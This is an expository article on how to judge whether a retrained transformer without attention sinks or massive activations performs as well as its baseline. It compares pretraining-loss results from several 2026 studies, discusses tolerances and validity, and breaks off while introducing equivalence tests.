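# When a retrained neural network counts as performing the same task

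## What a retraining experiment claims and where performance comes in

Counterfactual retraining is a method for finding out why a trained neural network has a particular internal structure. A researcher changes one element of the recipe that produced the network, trains again from scratch and checks whether the structure still arises. The network from the original recipe is the baseline, and the network from the changed recipe is the variant. If the variant lacks the structure and performs as well as the baseline, the researcher concludes that the task did not require the structure. The method addresses the broader question of whether structure in trained networks reflects selection by the task or an accident of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training.

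The conclusion depends on what "performs as well" means, and researchers test this in very different ways. One compares a single number at the end of training, another compares exam scores, and another looks at inputs unlike anything in the training data. Most of the worked examples come from language models, because researchers have repeatedly tried to train away two peculiar structures in them, attention sinks and massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that a change of recipe can suppress either one without degrading language modelling, though published findings on removing such outliers conflict.

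### Language models, loss and two odd structures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The pretraining loss, measured in nats, is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability over held-out text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.303 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the same model would have a perplexity of 10. Near that value, a change of 0.1 in perplexity corresponds to a change of about 0.01 nats in loss.

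Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block reads a normalized copy of the vectors, computes an update and adds it to what was there:

h(next) = h + F(norm(h))

The running sum is the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so a very large value that one block writes stays until a later block adds its negative.

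Feed-forward blocks work on each token separately, while attention blocks move information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads. For a token at position i, a head computes a score s(i, j) for that token and for each earlier one, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)), summed over all positions k up to i

The head's output is the average of the tokens' value vectors under these weights. Wang (2026) points out in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that because the weights always sum to one, a head must assign its full weight even when no token is relevant. Trained models put it on a fixed position, usually the first token, whose value vector they have learned to make small, so the average is close to zero. A token that receives a large share of attention in this way, regardless of its content, is called an attention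 sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) fed 40-token inputs to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and found that tokens in the second half gave on average 56 per cent of their attention to position 1, across all heads in layers 4 to 11.

Massive activations are extreme values in the residual stream, often several orders of magnitude above the typical scale, that appear in a few channels of a few tokens' vectors. They are one kind of outlier, which is any activation far larger than is typical. Sun and colleagues traced them through several models. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the extreme values, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding the opposite sign. The affected channels spike together, in almost fixed ratios. The tokens involved are often the same ones that act as attention sinks, which is one reason to suspect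 that massive activations and attention sinks share a function or an accidental cause.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The baseline has structure S and performs task T.
2. The variant lacks S.
3. The variant also performs T.
4. So T does not require S.

The conclusion denies that every network that performs T has S. One counterexample is enough to refute that universal claim, so strictly the argument needs only the variant, which performs T without S. The baseline shows that S arises when nobody intervenes, and it sets the standard for performing T. Predicting text has no natural pass mark, so for a language model "performs T" comes to mean "performs T as well as the baseline does".

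Researchers need to measure whether the variant lacks S, because a plausible change may leave S in place. Wang trained matched models of 10 to 350 million parameters on web text. They differed only in their attention mechanism and were trained on the data in the same order. A gate that scales each value vector based on its own content lowered the loss but left the attention sink in place. A mechanism that depends on the query, the vector used to find content relevant to a token, removed the sink, so only the model with this mechanism could serve as a counterexample.

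The premise that the variant performs T is harder to assess because it depends on a match criterion, which is a set of measures on which the variant must equal the baseline, each within a tolerance. A tolerance is the largest difference that still counts as a match, and the researcher should fix it before comparing. If the criterion is too loose, a variant that performs meaningfully worse will pass, and a structure that the task needed will look dispensable. If it is too strict, variants that do perform the task will fail. With a tolerance of zero, even a second run of the baseline recipe under a different random seed would fail to match the first. Every variant would fail too, so any structure, even an accidental one, would look necessary.

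A match in performance refutes the claim that S is necessary, but even under a sensible criterion, a failed match proves little by itself. S may be necessary, or the change that removed it may have hurt performance in some other way, such as by making training less stable.

Retraining is also easy to confuse with ablation, where a researcher disables part of a finished network. In the GPT-2 study, Ran-Milo and colleagues set one learned component, the query bias, to zero, and average attention to the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.251. When they replaced the first position's positional encoding (the vector that marks where a token stands) with the second position's, that attention fell to 0.017. Judged by ablation, both components are necessary for the sink. Yet sinks also form in architectures built without query biases, and in architectures without explicit positional encodings. Ablation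 shows what a finished network depends on now, after the rest of it has adapted to the parts it was trained with. To find out whether another solution was available, a researcher has to train a network without the part. The other architectures provide weaker evidence of this than a matched retraining would, since they differ from GPT-2 in many other ways.

### A case with an exact success measure

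*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) uses a task simple enough that it is clear what counts as performing it. Each input is a sequence of vectors that starts with a fixed beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which has no content. Every other token has random content, and one of them, at a random position, is marked as the trigger. At the trigger's position, the network must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. At every other position, it must output the zero vector. This pattern imitates attention heads in real language models, such as one in Gemma 7B that becomes active on apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS.

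The success measure is a loss, the largest distance between output and target at any position in any possible sequence. A loss of zero means perfect performance on every input.

For a single layer of softmax attention, the theorem has this form. Choose how strong a sink has to be, say a weight of at least 1 − ε on BOS, and choose a small probability δ of exceptions. Then some positive loss η exists such that every network with loss at or below η has a sink that strong at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof goes by contradiction:

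- At position 1, BOS can attend only to itself and must output zero. Its value vector is therefore nearly zero, which makes it a harmless place to put weight.
- Suppose that at some other non-trigger position the head puts appreciable weight on a token with content. The output there must still be nearly zero. By reducing the case to very short sequences, Ran-Milo shows that contributions cannot simply cancel, so that token's value vector must be nearly zero too.
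- If this happens with more than negligible probability, there are two such tokens that differ clearly in one content coordinate and agree in the others.
- Put either of them directly before a trigger at position 3. The two correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. But the network has erased both tokens, so its two outputs can differ only along one fixed direction, that of the trigger's own value vector. It must get at least one average wrong, and its loss cannot be small.

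ReLU attention does not need a sink. It replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the attention weights need not sum to one. Ran-Milo gives explicit parameters for which a trigger assigns a score of 1 to every token except BOS, and any other token assigns a score of 0 to everything. After division by the number of tokens so far, excluding BOS, the output is exactly the average at the trigger and exactly zero elsewhere. The loss is therefore zero, and BOS receives no attention. Plain ReLU attention cannot compute averages without this added division, but a softmax network would still need a sink even with a similar rescaling.

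Trained networks behaved as the theory predicts. Ran-Milo trained the softmax and ReLU networks on sequences of 16 tokens until each one's worst error in a batch of 128 fell below 0.01. On 1,000 test sequences, the softmax network put nearly all its weight on BOS at every non-trigger position, and the ReLU network put almost none there. For networks with more layers, the theorem guarantees only a sink in at least one layer at some non-trigger position. A softmax network with four layers of four heads had a head that put almost no weight on BOS, alongside others with strong sinks. The worst error in a batch is a slightly weaker test than the worst error over all possible inputs, and the theorem doesn't specify a value for η, so the experiments support the theorem but are not strict instances of it.

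On the same task, a softmax network whose value vectors are all zero outputs zero everywhere and needs no sink. Its output is exactly right at 15 positions of a 16-token sequence, so it would pass a loose criterion that required only 90 per cent of positions to be correct. The sink would then look dispensable, although the network never computes an average.

The task requires a sink if softmax attention is held fixed, but not if the researcher may change the attention function. Ran-Milo does not claim that all architectures need a sink, but remarks that the proof extends to any attention mechanism in which the weights at a position sum to at least some positive constant and inserting another token never raises the weight on an existing one. A claim that a task requires something is always relative to a class of networks, and a retraining experiment enlarges that class to include networks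 with the changes it makes.

What the change adds also matters. Replacing softmax with ReLU is a compensated removal, meaning that it removes a structure but adds something that can do the same job. The task still requires a way to output nothing, and a ReLU head can output zero without a sink. Penalizing attention to BOS while keeping the softmax would be an uncompensated removal. Ran-Milo expects such a penalty either to spoil the zero outputs or to make the network build an equivalent sink elsewhere.

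The verdict also depends on how the task is defined. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) prove that a sink is the only way for an idle head to output exactly zero, under geometric conditions on the token vectors that they find satisfied in pretrained models. If the head only has to avoid mixing information between tokens, each token can attend to itself instead, a pattern they call diagonal attention. Heads with at least 40 per cent of their attention on the diagonal made up 6 per cent of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5 per cent in Gemma 7B. If the rest of the network only needs the head not to mix information between tokens, defining the task as outputting exactly zero makes the sink necessary by definition.

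Súkeník and colleagues also object to the assumption in Ran-Milo's proof that any two tokens able to occur together somewhere in a sequence can also occur at positions 2 and 3. The toy task satisfies this by construction. Real text fits it less well, since many word pairs that are common mid-document almost never open one. Súkeník and colleagues' own result takes positions into account and doesn't need the assumption. They recover Ran-Milo's main theorem from a more general version of that theorem, so the objection limits the original proof more than it weakens the conclusion.

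### Two readings of "task"

In the toy case, the number that training lowers is nearly the same as what anyone would want from the network, though Ran-Milo trained on the average error and judged by the worst one. With a language model, the two differ. "Task" can mean the objective that training optimizes, chiefly the next-token loss, or the competence people want in use, such as correct answers on unfamiliar input, or steady behaviour over a long document or on cheaper hardware.

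A claim about what training selects for can be tested by comparing values of the training objective alone, because the optimizer changes weights only in response to that objective. If a variant without the structure reaches the same value, then reaching that value did not depend on the structure. If the variant later failed on documents longer than any it saw in training, the failure would matter to users, but it would not bear on the claim about selection because it did not influence any weight update.

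Training commonly adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the objective, so two networks that predict equally well can still differ on the full objective. Súkeník and colleagues work out the penalty in a simplified setting where all token vectors are at right angles to one another. For a sequence of n tokens including BOS, the penalty is κ√n for the query and key weights that produce a sink and κn for those that produce diagonal attention, where κ sets how sharply attention concentrates. At 100 tokens, these are 10κ and 100κ. Training can therefore favour a sink over an alternative that predicts just as well. A match on pretraining loss shows that a network can predict equally well without the sink, but not that it does equally well on the full objective.

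A claim that engineers can safely remove a structure needs the competence reading. Sun and colleagues make their claim about language-modelling performance, so it bears directly on whether training selected for the structure. It bears on safe removal only to the extent that language-modelling performance tracks what users need. A variant might end with a slightly worse loss and still serve its users just as well. In that case, training selected for a structure that users don't need.

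### Treatment effects and four kinds of validity

Experimenters in the social sciences have long had a vocabulary for such problems, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, adapt it to large models. The training recipe ψ is everything about training that a researcher can control, including architecture, data and random seeds. A treatment a is a change to the recipe. An outcome y is any property of interest, such as the loss or a benchmark score. The recipe-specific treatment effect is

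τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

that is, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for that particular recipe. In these terms a retraining experiment estimates the effects of one treatment on two sorts of outcome. The effect on the structure should be large. The effect on performance should lie within the tolerance for every measure in the match criterion, and the premise that the variant also performs T amounts to this.

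Such an estimate can go wrong in four ways, each with its own kind of validity.

*Statistical validity* concerns whether a few noisy runs are enough to estimate the average precisely. Wang tested a sink logit, an extra softmax slot that no token occupies and whose value is zero, which lets an attention head put weight on nothing. At 350 million parameters, it improved the loss by 0.0103 nats over three seeds, with a standard error of 0.0084. This result is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large.

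*Internal validity* concerns whether the change caused the difference. Wang's matched variants have high internal validity because they differ only in the attention mechanism. It is low when comparing published architectures, which differ in many ways at once.

An experiment has *external validity* if an effect found for one recipe also holds for the recipe of interest. The usual worry is model size, since researchers mostly run these experiments on proxy models, which are smaller or trained for less time than the models they want to know about.

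A study has *construct validity* if the treatment and the outcome, as the researcher implemented them, represent what the question is about. König and colleagues give an example of a proxy outcome, which is pretraining loss used in place of benchmark scores after further training. They accept a proxy y′ for the target y if the treatment has the same effect on both: τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ). When the question concerns the training objective, and the weight penalty is set aside, final loss is the target itself and the condition holds trivially. When the question concerns competence in use, final loss is a proxy, and this particular change to the recipe must have the same effect on loss as on competence. A good correlation between loss and competence across ordinary models does not establish this, because ordinary models mostly share the structure that the researcher removed from the variant.

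## Equal final loss

Researchers usually decide whether a variant performs as well as its baseline by comparing their final pretraining losses. This is the natural measure for a claim about what training selects for. It also takes little compute, because every token of held-out text contributes to the average and a few million tokens give a stable figure. The loss responds to minor changes in the training recipe, even in models too small to answer exam questions.

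In 2026, two groups used this measure and reached opposite conclusions. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and concluded that attention sinks and massive activations can each be removed without measurably harming the loss. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models and argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that successful training depends on the function outliers serve. Both groups tried replacing the network's normalization layers with a simpler function, DynamicTanh. The loss fell by about 0.01 nats in Sun's study and rose by about 0.25 nats in Qiu and Huang's.

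### What baseline and variant must share

The baseline and the variant need the same training text and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that produces longer tokens, which are harder to predict, raises the loss even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. Absolute losses from different studies are therefore seldom comparable. The baseline of Sun and colleagues reaches a perplexity of 10.1, or 2.313 nats, on the web corpus C4 after training on another web corpus, and Qiu and colleagues report a final loss of 1.964 nats for theirs, but only the differences within each study are informative.

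The number of training tokens matters a great deal. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training of their baseline from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5. That is 0.061 nats, more than most of the differences in dispute, so a small gap in loss can stand for a good deal of extra training. The runs must also be at the same point in their schedules. The baseline's learning rate, which sets how large a step the optimizer takes at each update, falls to a tenth of its peak by the end. A run that kept the peak rate throughout finished at 10.7, so a finished baseline would beat an identical network stopped halfway. (The stated budget of 100 billion tokens does not agree with the listed settings, where 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens make 10 billion. The variants share these settings, so the comparison between them survives either way.)

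When two networks have different numbers of parameters, the resulting difference in loss can be mistaken for the effect of a missing structure. Sun and colleagues cut the size of each attention head from 128 dimensions to 8 while keeping 32 heads. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0 to 4.1 per cent, and perplexity rose to 11.3. But this also shrank the attention weight matrices to a sixteenth of their size. When they restored the matrices' original size by using 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 11.0 per cent of heads had a sink and perplexity was 10.7. The lost parameters had therefore caused about half of the increase in loss, measured in nats.

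Qiu and colleagues guard against this by narrowing the feed-forward blocks whenever a variant adds parameters elsewhere. Sun and colleagues leave the rest of the configuration fixed, so any variant that adds weights has more parameters than the baseline.

Models with equal parameter counts can use different amounts of compute. GatedNorm, a small gate that Qiu and colleagues place after each normalization layer, adds 3.7 million parameters to a 2-billion-parameter model. That is an increase of about 0.2 per cent, although they report 2 per cent. In a test on eight-layer networks, GatedNorm slowed training by 8.1 per cent at a hidden size of 2,048 and by 3.6 per cent at 8,192. A comparison at equal tokens ignores this slowdown. That doesn't matter if the question is whether the task requires a structure, but an engineer with a fixed budget would use the time saved to train the baseline on more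 text.

Tuning effort is the hardest thing to equalize. The best learning rate depends on the architecture, and researchers have usually chosen the standard rate to suit the baseline. Running both networks at that rate therefore favours the baseline. Equal tuning means giving each network the same search, with as many trials over as suitable a range, and comparing the best results. Sun and colleagues tried five rates on their baseline:

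| Learning rate | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| 0.0003 (used for the baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |

A poor learning rate both worsens the loss and weakens the sinks. So does a poor setting of β₂, which controls how long the optimizer remembers the size of past gradients. With β₂ at 0.999 instead of 0.95, perplexity was 10.7, and 20.9 per cent of heads had a sink. Bad tuning could therefore make a variant both lose its sinks and predict worse, which would look like evidence that sinks help prediction. Sun and colleagues treat the share of heads with a sink as a sign of healthy optimization, but in their own results, the run that kept its peak learning rate had sinks in 56.8 per cent of heads, more than the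 baseline, and a worse perplexity.

They also trained a model without weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Its largest activation reached 12,275, its perplexity was 10.4, and 33.8 per cent of its heads had a sink. The fall in sinks fits Súkeník and colleagues' argument that weight decay favours sinks over diagonal attention, although a third of heads still had sinks without it.

Unequal tuning can bias a comparison in either direction. A variant trained at an unsuitable learning rate does worse than it could have, so if it still matches the baseline, the match is valid, but if it falls short, the learning rate may be the cause. A poorly tuned baseline is too easy to match. Sun and colleagues trained their variants with the baseline's settings and did not tune them separately, so their positive results hold as long as the baseline is good. The baseline's best perplexity, 10.0, is a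 fairer standard than the 10.1 they use. Qiu and colleagues tried four learning rates for every DynamicTanh configuration but don't describe a similar search for the rest, which all ran at 0.0043.

### Seven billion parameters and no measurable penalty

Sun and colleagues count a head as having a sink if some position in the first half of a 64-token input receives more than 30 per cent of the attention on average. Their main results are below, with perplexities converted into differences in loss.

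| Variant | Perplexity | Difference from baseline (nats) | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | – | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | −0.03 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, input normalization for queries and keys only | 10.0 | −0.01 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | −0.01 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Conditional gate, one per channel | 10.0 | −0.01 | 4.5% | 202 |
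| Conditional gate, one per head | 10.1 | 0.00 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Conditional gate, one per token | 10.2 | +0.01 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate, one per channel | 10.1 | 0.00 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second normalization at the output of each block, which limits what the block can write into the residual stream. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β, where α, γ and β are learned. It squashes each channel into a bounded range independently of the others. Both changes suppress massive activations but leave the attention sinks in place. In the DynamicTanh model, heads still use the first token as a fixed place to put attention, but this no longer requires an extreme activation to mark the token.

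A conditional gate multiplies the output of attention by a factor that the network computes from the current token's representation. Adding one gate per head or per channel removed nearly all the sinks. The control, a fixed gate whose learned factors are the same for every input, barely affected them. Gates that depended only on a token's position or initial embedding also left many sinks. The gate replaces the sink only when it can respond to information the network has computed from the context, which supports the view that a sink switches a head off when its output would not be useful.

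The conditional gates also removed massive activations, so they do not show that sinks can disappear while massive activations remain. Sun and colleagues base that claim on a change to the context lengths used in training.

The perplexities are rounded to one decimal place, so two models listed at 10.1 can differ by almost 0.01 nats. Each configuration has only one figure, with no spread across random seeds. "Without measurable degradation" therefore means within roughly 0.01 nats, plus or minus an unknown amount of seed noise. Only sandwich normalization beats the baseline by clearly more than the rounding error, and it still leads by 0.02 nats when the baseline uses its best learning rate.

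### Two billion parameters and a large penalty

Qiu and colleagues start from a theory of what outliers are for. RMSNorm, the usual normalization layer, divides a vector x by its root mean square and multiplies each channel by a learned weight:

RMSNorm(x) = λ ⊙ x / rms(x)

If one channel holds an enormous value, the root mean square is large, and dividing by it shrinks every other channel. The learned weights then keep the enormous value from dominating the result. In one of their models, most weights were close to 1, but the outlier channel's weight fell as low as 0.004.

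Suppose the outlier accounts for a fraction r of the vector's length and its weight is at most ε times the largest weight. The root mean square of the output is then at most

λ_max · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

With r = 0.9 and a very small ε, the bound falls to 0.44 times its value without the outlier. Changing one number can scale all the other channels up or down. Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling and think that attention sinks have the same effect inside the softmax, where the head's output shrinks as more weight goes to a token with a tiny value vector. They also identify a third kind of outlier, the residual sink, which is a channel that is large for nearly every token rather than for a few. DynamicTanh acts on each channel separately, so a large value in one channel cannot rescale the others.

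These results come from their 2-billion-parameter models, trained on 120 billion tokens. "Gated attention" is a conditional gate on the output of attention, and "closest counterpart" is the model Qiu and colleagues chose for the comparison.

| Variant | Learning rate | Largest activation | Final loss | Against plain baseline | Against closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 | – | – |
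| Gated attention | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| DynamicTanh | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 | +0.252 | +0.252 (printed as 0.259) |
| DynamicTanh, gated attention | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 | +0.077 | +0.084 |
| DynamicTanh, gated attention, gate after each DynamicTanh | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 | +0.005 | +0.018 |
| Activations clipped at 100 | 0.0043 | – | diverged | – | – |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 | +0.006 |
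| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 0.0043 | 10 | 1.960 | −0.004 | +0.003 |
| Sigmoid GLU | 0.0043 | 1,300 | 1.975 | +0.011 | +0.011 |
| Gated attention, sigmoid GLU | 0.0043 | 800 | 1.955 | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm, sigmoid GLU | 0.0043 | 280 | 1.948 | −0.016 | −0.003 |

The printed gap of 0.259 for plain DynamicTanh is probably an error. Its loss of 2.216 is 0.252 above the plain baseline's and 0.259 above the gated-attention model's, so the subtraction seems to use the wrong row. The 0.007 difference is too small to affect the argument.

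Clipping caps every value in the residual stream. The plain model's training broke down at a limit of 100 or lower, and its loss spiked frequently at 1,000. The sigmoid GLU is a gentler restriction. A feed-forward block in these models multiplies two projections of its input, after passing one through swish, a function with no upper limit. Replacing swish with a sigmoid keeps that factor between 0 and 1 and makes very large outputs rarer.

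Both changes do more than restrict outliers. A hard clip normally also blocks the gradient for any value beyond the limit, and a sigmoid changes what the feed-forward block can compute even where there are no outliers. In a more extreme example, Sun and colleagues replaced the whole feed-forward block with a single linear layer. The largest activation fell to 688 and perplexity rose to 12.5, an increase in loss of 0.213 nats. A linear layer can compute much less than the block it replaced, so this increase is not evidence that losing the outliers hurt the model.

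### Different tolerances

The penalty is 0.006 nats for clipping at 1,000 and 0.011 nats for the sigmoid GLU. At the precision Sun and colleagues used, the clipping penalty might not be visible, and the GLU penalty would appear as a difference of 0.1 in perplexity. The groups could have obtained the same results for these two changes and described them differently.

We also can't tell whether such gaps would recur in a second run, because Qiu and colleagues give only one loss per configuration. In Wang's test of the sink logit (the empty softmax slot) at 350 million parameters, the three seeds gave gains of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 nats. Depending on the seed, a single run could have suggested either no effect or a clear improvement. Larger models with longer training may vary less, but a gap of 0.006 from one pair of runs is weak evidence that outliers help.

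Tolerance cannot explain the DynamicTanh result. A gap of 0.252 nats would raise the 7-billion-parameter baseline's perplexity from 10.1 to about 13.0, but Sun and colleagues measured 10.0 with DynamicTanh.

### Different learning rates

Different learning rates may explain much of the conflict between the DynamicTanh results, though neither group has tested this. The Qwen baseline was trained at a rate of 0.0043. Plain DynamicTanh failed to converge at 0.001 or above and succeeded only at 0.0005, so Qiu and colleagues compared it with a baseline trained at more than eight times that rate. Sun and colleagues trained all their models at 0.0003, so their experiment did not test DynamicTanh in the range where Qiu and colleagues saw it fail.

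The sweep on the 7-billion-parameter baseline gives a rough idea of how much a low learning rate raises the loss by itself. An ordinary network with RMSNorm went from a perplexity of 10.0 at its best rate to 11.8 at an eighth of that rate. The loss therefore rose by 0.166 nats, about two thirds of the gap that Qiu and colleagues attribute to missing rescaling. This figure may not carry over, because the best rate depends on network size, batch size and length of training. DynamicTanh may also have a lower best rate than RMSNorm, in which case a rate of 0.0005 would raise its loss less than the baseline's.

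The direct test is to train the Qwen baseline at the low rate of 0.0005 as well. The rate would explain the gap if the baseline's loss rose to about 2.2, while DynamicTanh itself would be the cause if the loss stayed near 1.96.

Even under the first outcome, part of Qiu and colleagues' argument would hold. They claim that outliers help keep training stable, and a network that tolerates only small steps is less stable. But the penalty would then measure how far such a network gets in 120 billion tokens, and more training might close the gap, so it would not show that predicting text requires outliers.

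Experience with the variant may also make the tuning unequal, in a way that a table of learning rates would not show. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, both in the group of Sun and colleagues, also co-wrote *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), which both groups cite for DynamicTanh. They may have known which starting values make it train well.

Another possibility is that the two DynamicTanh networks lost different mechanisms. The 7-billion-parameter network has sinks in 61 per cent of its heads, so its heads can still adjust the size of their outputs. Qiu and colleagues list their plain DynamicTanh model as having no rescaling in attention. If their model did form few sinks, it lost both of the mechanisms in their theory, while the larger network lost only the massive activations.

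### Compensated and uncompensated removal

Plain DynamicTanh, clipping and the sigmoid GLU are uncompensated removals, while gated attention and GatedNorm are compensated ones. GatedNorm takes the output y of a normalization layer and multiplies each channel by a factor between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from y. The model can then scale channels down directly, so it relies less on outliers.

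Adding gates narrows the gap in loss between DynamicTanh and normalized models. With gated attention, the DynamicTanh model's loss is 0.084 nats above that of a normalized model with the same gate. Adding a gate after each DynamicTanh layer as well reduces the gap to 0.018 nats. The improvement from gated attention is hard to interpret because it also allowed a learning rate four times higher. The effect of the additional gates is clearer, since they lowered the loss by 0.072 nats with the learning rate unchanged at 0.002. The corresponding gates lowered a normalized model's loss by only 0.006 nats, which is good evidence that they restore something lost when DynamicTanh replaces normalization.

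These gaps use a different baseline at each step, which is right for measuring how much DynamicTanh increases the loss when everything else is the same. The plain baseline is a better standard for testing whether the task requires outliers, because it defines the performance that the variant has to match. The gaps from the plain baseline are 0.252, 0.077 and 0.005 nats. The last model has no activation above 53, whereas activations in the plain baseline reach 6,000.

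The clipped model with gated attention is a stronger example. No value in its residual stream exceeds 10, yet its loss is 0.004 nats lower than the plain baseline's, so a network can predict as well as the ordinary baseline without massive activations. Qiu and colleagues instead compare it with the unclipped gated model and report that its loss is 0.003 higher, so clipping may still make a gated model somewhat worse.

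In a compensated removal, the added component may improve the loss for unrelated reasons and so hide the harm done by the removal. Wang found that gates on value vectors also filter out irrelevant content, a benefit separate from letting a head output nothing. In the 350-million-parameter models, this filtering lowered the loss by a further 0.008 to 0.009 nats once a sink logit was in place. A gate could therefore hide a loss increase of that size.

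Qiu and colleagues tested this by replacing the separate factor for each channel with one factor for the whole vector, which can rescale the vector but cannot select among channels. This reduced residual sinks about as much, but the performance gain disappeared, leaving final performance close to the baseline's. This suggests that the match with the baseline does not depend on an unrelated gain.

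Compensation can also move a structure instead of removing it. PreAffine, another variant from Qiu and colleagues, multiplies each channel by a learned factor just before RMSNorm. In the model with gated attention, it cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and improved the loss by 0.003 nats. In a larger model, however, one learned factor had grown to 7.19, while the same channel's weight after normalization was 0.06. The network was still inflating one channel to shrink the others, but it did so inside the normalization step, so a researcher who measured only the residual stream would overstate how much of the structure had been removed.

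The two groups largely agree about models with compensation. Both find that a suitable gate removes most sinks and reduces massive activations without raising the loss. Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling essential for training in their subtitle, but their gated models show that the rescaling doesn't have to come from outliers. The groups still disagree about plain DynamicTanh, since Sun and colleagues matched their baseline with it without adding a gate.

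### Later evidence

Neither group has publicly changed its position. Sun and colleagues presented *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and the paper's abstract still calls the joint appearance of the two structures largely an architectural artifact. At the same conference, Qiu's *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* described outliers as "essential mechanisms" for rescaling.

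Wang's matched models support the compensated result for sinks. At 124 million parameters, the sink logit cut the first token's share of attention from 6.0 to 0.5 per cent, because the surplus attention went to the empty slot it provides. The value vector at the first token returned to an ordinary size. The loss improved by 0.0052 nats, with a standard error of 0.0025. At 50 million parameters, it improved by 0.0068 nats, with a standard error of 0.0003, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

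Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) offer a different explanation of massive activations in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. Training sends gradients back along the same attention weights that carry values forward. For the value vector v(s) of a token s, the gradient is

∇v(s) = Σ α(t, s) · g(t), summed over all positions t from s onwards

where g(t) is the gradient at the head's output for position t. If many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients pile up there. RMSNorm weakens a gradient on its way back roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the vector it normalized, so a huge activation at the first token protects earlier layers from the pile-up. On this account, massive activations serve the training process more than the finished network.

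To test this, Chen and colleagues scaled each value vector v by ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C), where C is a learned constant for each head. The scaling weakens gradients through small value vectors, which sink tokens typically have. In a baseline model with 0.3 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token was 40.3 times the average over the next 31 tokens (median across layers). The scaling reduced this ratio to 5.6. Massive activations shrank sharply, but the sinks remained. A model with 1 billion parameters and the same change performed about as well as its baseline on standard tests.

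The scaling also shrinks small value vectors when the model makes a prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control that predicts with the original value vectors and applies the scaling only when it computes gradients. Massive activations shrank by about as much as with the full scaling, which shows that they depend on how gradients flow during training. The control has no gate or new normalization, and it can compute the same functions as the baseline. If it also matched the baseline's final loss, it would be a cleaner counterexample than any compensated removal. But Chen and colleagues describe performance comparisons only for the full scaling, so we don't know whether the control learned the task as well as the baseline.

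## How close is close enough

In one of the two conflicting 2026 studies, a gap of 0.006 nats counts as harm, and the rounding in the other could hide a gap that small. To claim that a variant with such a gap matches its baseline, a researcher has to state how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller, which an ordinary significance test doesn't do.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

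A significance test starts from the hypothesis that two networks perform equally and checks whether the data contradict it. If they don't, the networks may be equal, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that models shrunk to save memory are "near-lossless", points out that a small enough evaluation can fail to detect any difference. The project's registered plan therefore rules out treating a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

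In retraining experiments, mistaking "no significant difference" for a match favours researchers who want to show that a structure is dispensable. Fewer runs and a shorter test make them more likely to succeed.

A non-significant result may not rule out a large difference. Wang's three-seed test of the sink logit at 350 million parameters found an average improvement of 0.0103 nats, with a p-value of about 0.34. But the data are also compatible with an improvement of 0.03 nats, which is larger than most of the gaps in dispute.

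### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Let Δ be the variant's expected loss minus the baseline's, so that a positive value means the variant is worse, and let δ be the tolerance. The hypotheses are

H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ    against    H₁: |Δ| < δ

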